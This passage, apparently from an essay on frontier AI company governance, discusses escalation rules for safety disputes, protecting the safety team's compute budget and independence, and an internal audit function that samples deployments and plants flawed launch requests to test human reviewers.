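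| They disagree too | The chief executive, in writing | Two days | The work stays paused |
| The head of the safety team appeals | The board's safety committee | Two days | A launch waits, but work that staff can easily undo may resume |

A dispute that went through every stage would take just over five days and cost about $15.5 million at the rate in the example. That is expensive, but the safety team could keep testing throughout. If the committee did not reply in time, the record would go to the full board and the chief executive's decision would stand, so that a director could not block it simply by being away.

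If a launch would break a commitment, an additional rule should require the company to tell whoever received the promise before it launches. Suppose a company promised a government institute two weeks with a model before launch, and the institute has had it for only five days. The chief executive can decide that the risk of launching is acceptable, but the launch would still break the promise. Telling the institute first would not force the company to keep its word, but it would give the institute a chance to object and make the chief executive take responsibility for the breach while she could still avoid it.

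### Protecting the budget and the people

Any calculation on 1 June would have made testing look too expensive, mainly because management had slowed it down with the April loan of computers. By then the safety team had done five days of a twelve-day job. Waiting another seven days would have cost $21 million in the example, slightly more than the $20 million the testing was worth, so the chief executive could have defended the launch on financial grounds. But if she had returned the computers that morning, the remaining tests would have taken about two and a third days, and the delay would have cost $7 million.

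The board should set a minimum amount of computing power for the safety team, which management could reduce only with the consent of the team's head or the board. The board should also approve the head's appointment, pay and dismissal, and any reorganisation that changes whom she reports to. Her pay should not depend on launches. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing an overseer's independence by asking who can fire the overseer and who pays the pension. For outside supervisors, they propose a fund that all participating companies pay into, so that no company pays its own supervisor directly.

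A board can come under pressure as well. Stix and colleagues warn that the value of an outside board depends on who can disband or overrule it, citing OpenAI's former board as an example. In 2023 that board dismissed Altman, and after protests inside and outside the company some of its members had to resign. The board had the formal authority to remove him but could not make the decision last. Internal rules can make it slower and more embarrassing for management to take control of the safety team, but they cannot rule it out.

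Safety staff also need protection from unfair blame. After a serious failure, Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge people by how they made the decision: whether they disclosed the evidence, admitted uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. If only the outcome counted, a head of safety could avoid blame by refusing everything, as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. For similar reasons, a company should not measure success by the number of stops. A high number could come from an alert safety team or from careless researchers.

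### Who checks that people follow the rules?

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent audit team, independent of senior management, that reports to the board. The head of the safety team would tell the board how risky a model is, and the head of audit would tell it how far to trust that assessment. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is following its safety framework. They could also act as a contact for employees who do not trust their managers with a complaint.

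Auditors should start from the list of models that people used and then look for the matching notices, because starting from the notices would miss any deployment that nobody reported. They could check a random sample instead of every deployment. If staff failed to report 5 per cent of several hundred internal deployments, a random sample of 45 would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one unreported deployment.

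An AI company's auditors could also plant mistakes, such as a launch request with an obvious flaw, and see whether anyone rejects them. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security staff are already tested this way, with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray screens. Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on the monitoring software of Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for the people who review what the software flags. The results would probably overstate reviewers' usual performance a little, because reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention.

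Schuett accepts that auditors would cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit might have found flaws that added weeks or months. At $3 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost $90 million, more than twice the expected harm in the example. Auditors should therefore do most of their work during training, and their approval should not become another requirement for every launch. If they found that an important test was worthless, they could tell the board, which could decide whether to wait.

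He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He suggests hiring some people from each field and training them in the other. Outside auditors can partly offset the managers' influence, though they usually know less about the company.

When auditors find a missed notice, the company's response will affect whether staff report the next one. People will hide mistakes if the company punishes every one, but teams will stop sending notices if it never does. The company could treat a mistake reported within a day as a reason to improve the gate, and treat repeated or concealed bypasses as misconduct. Under that rule, the engineer who connected the model in March could have reported the mistake the next morning, when the safety team still had at least two months before the launch.
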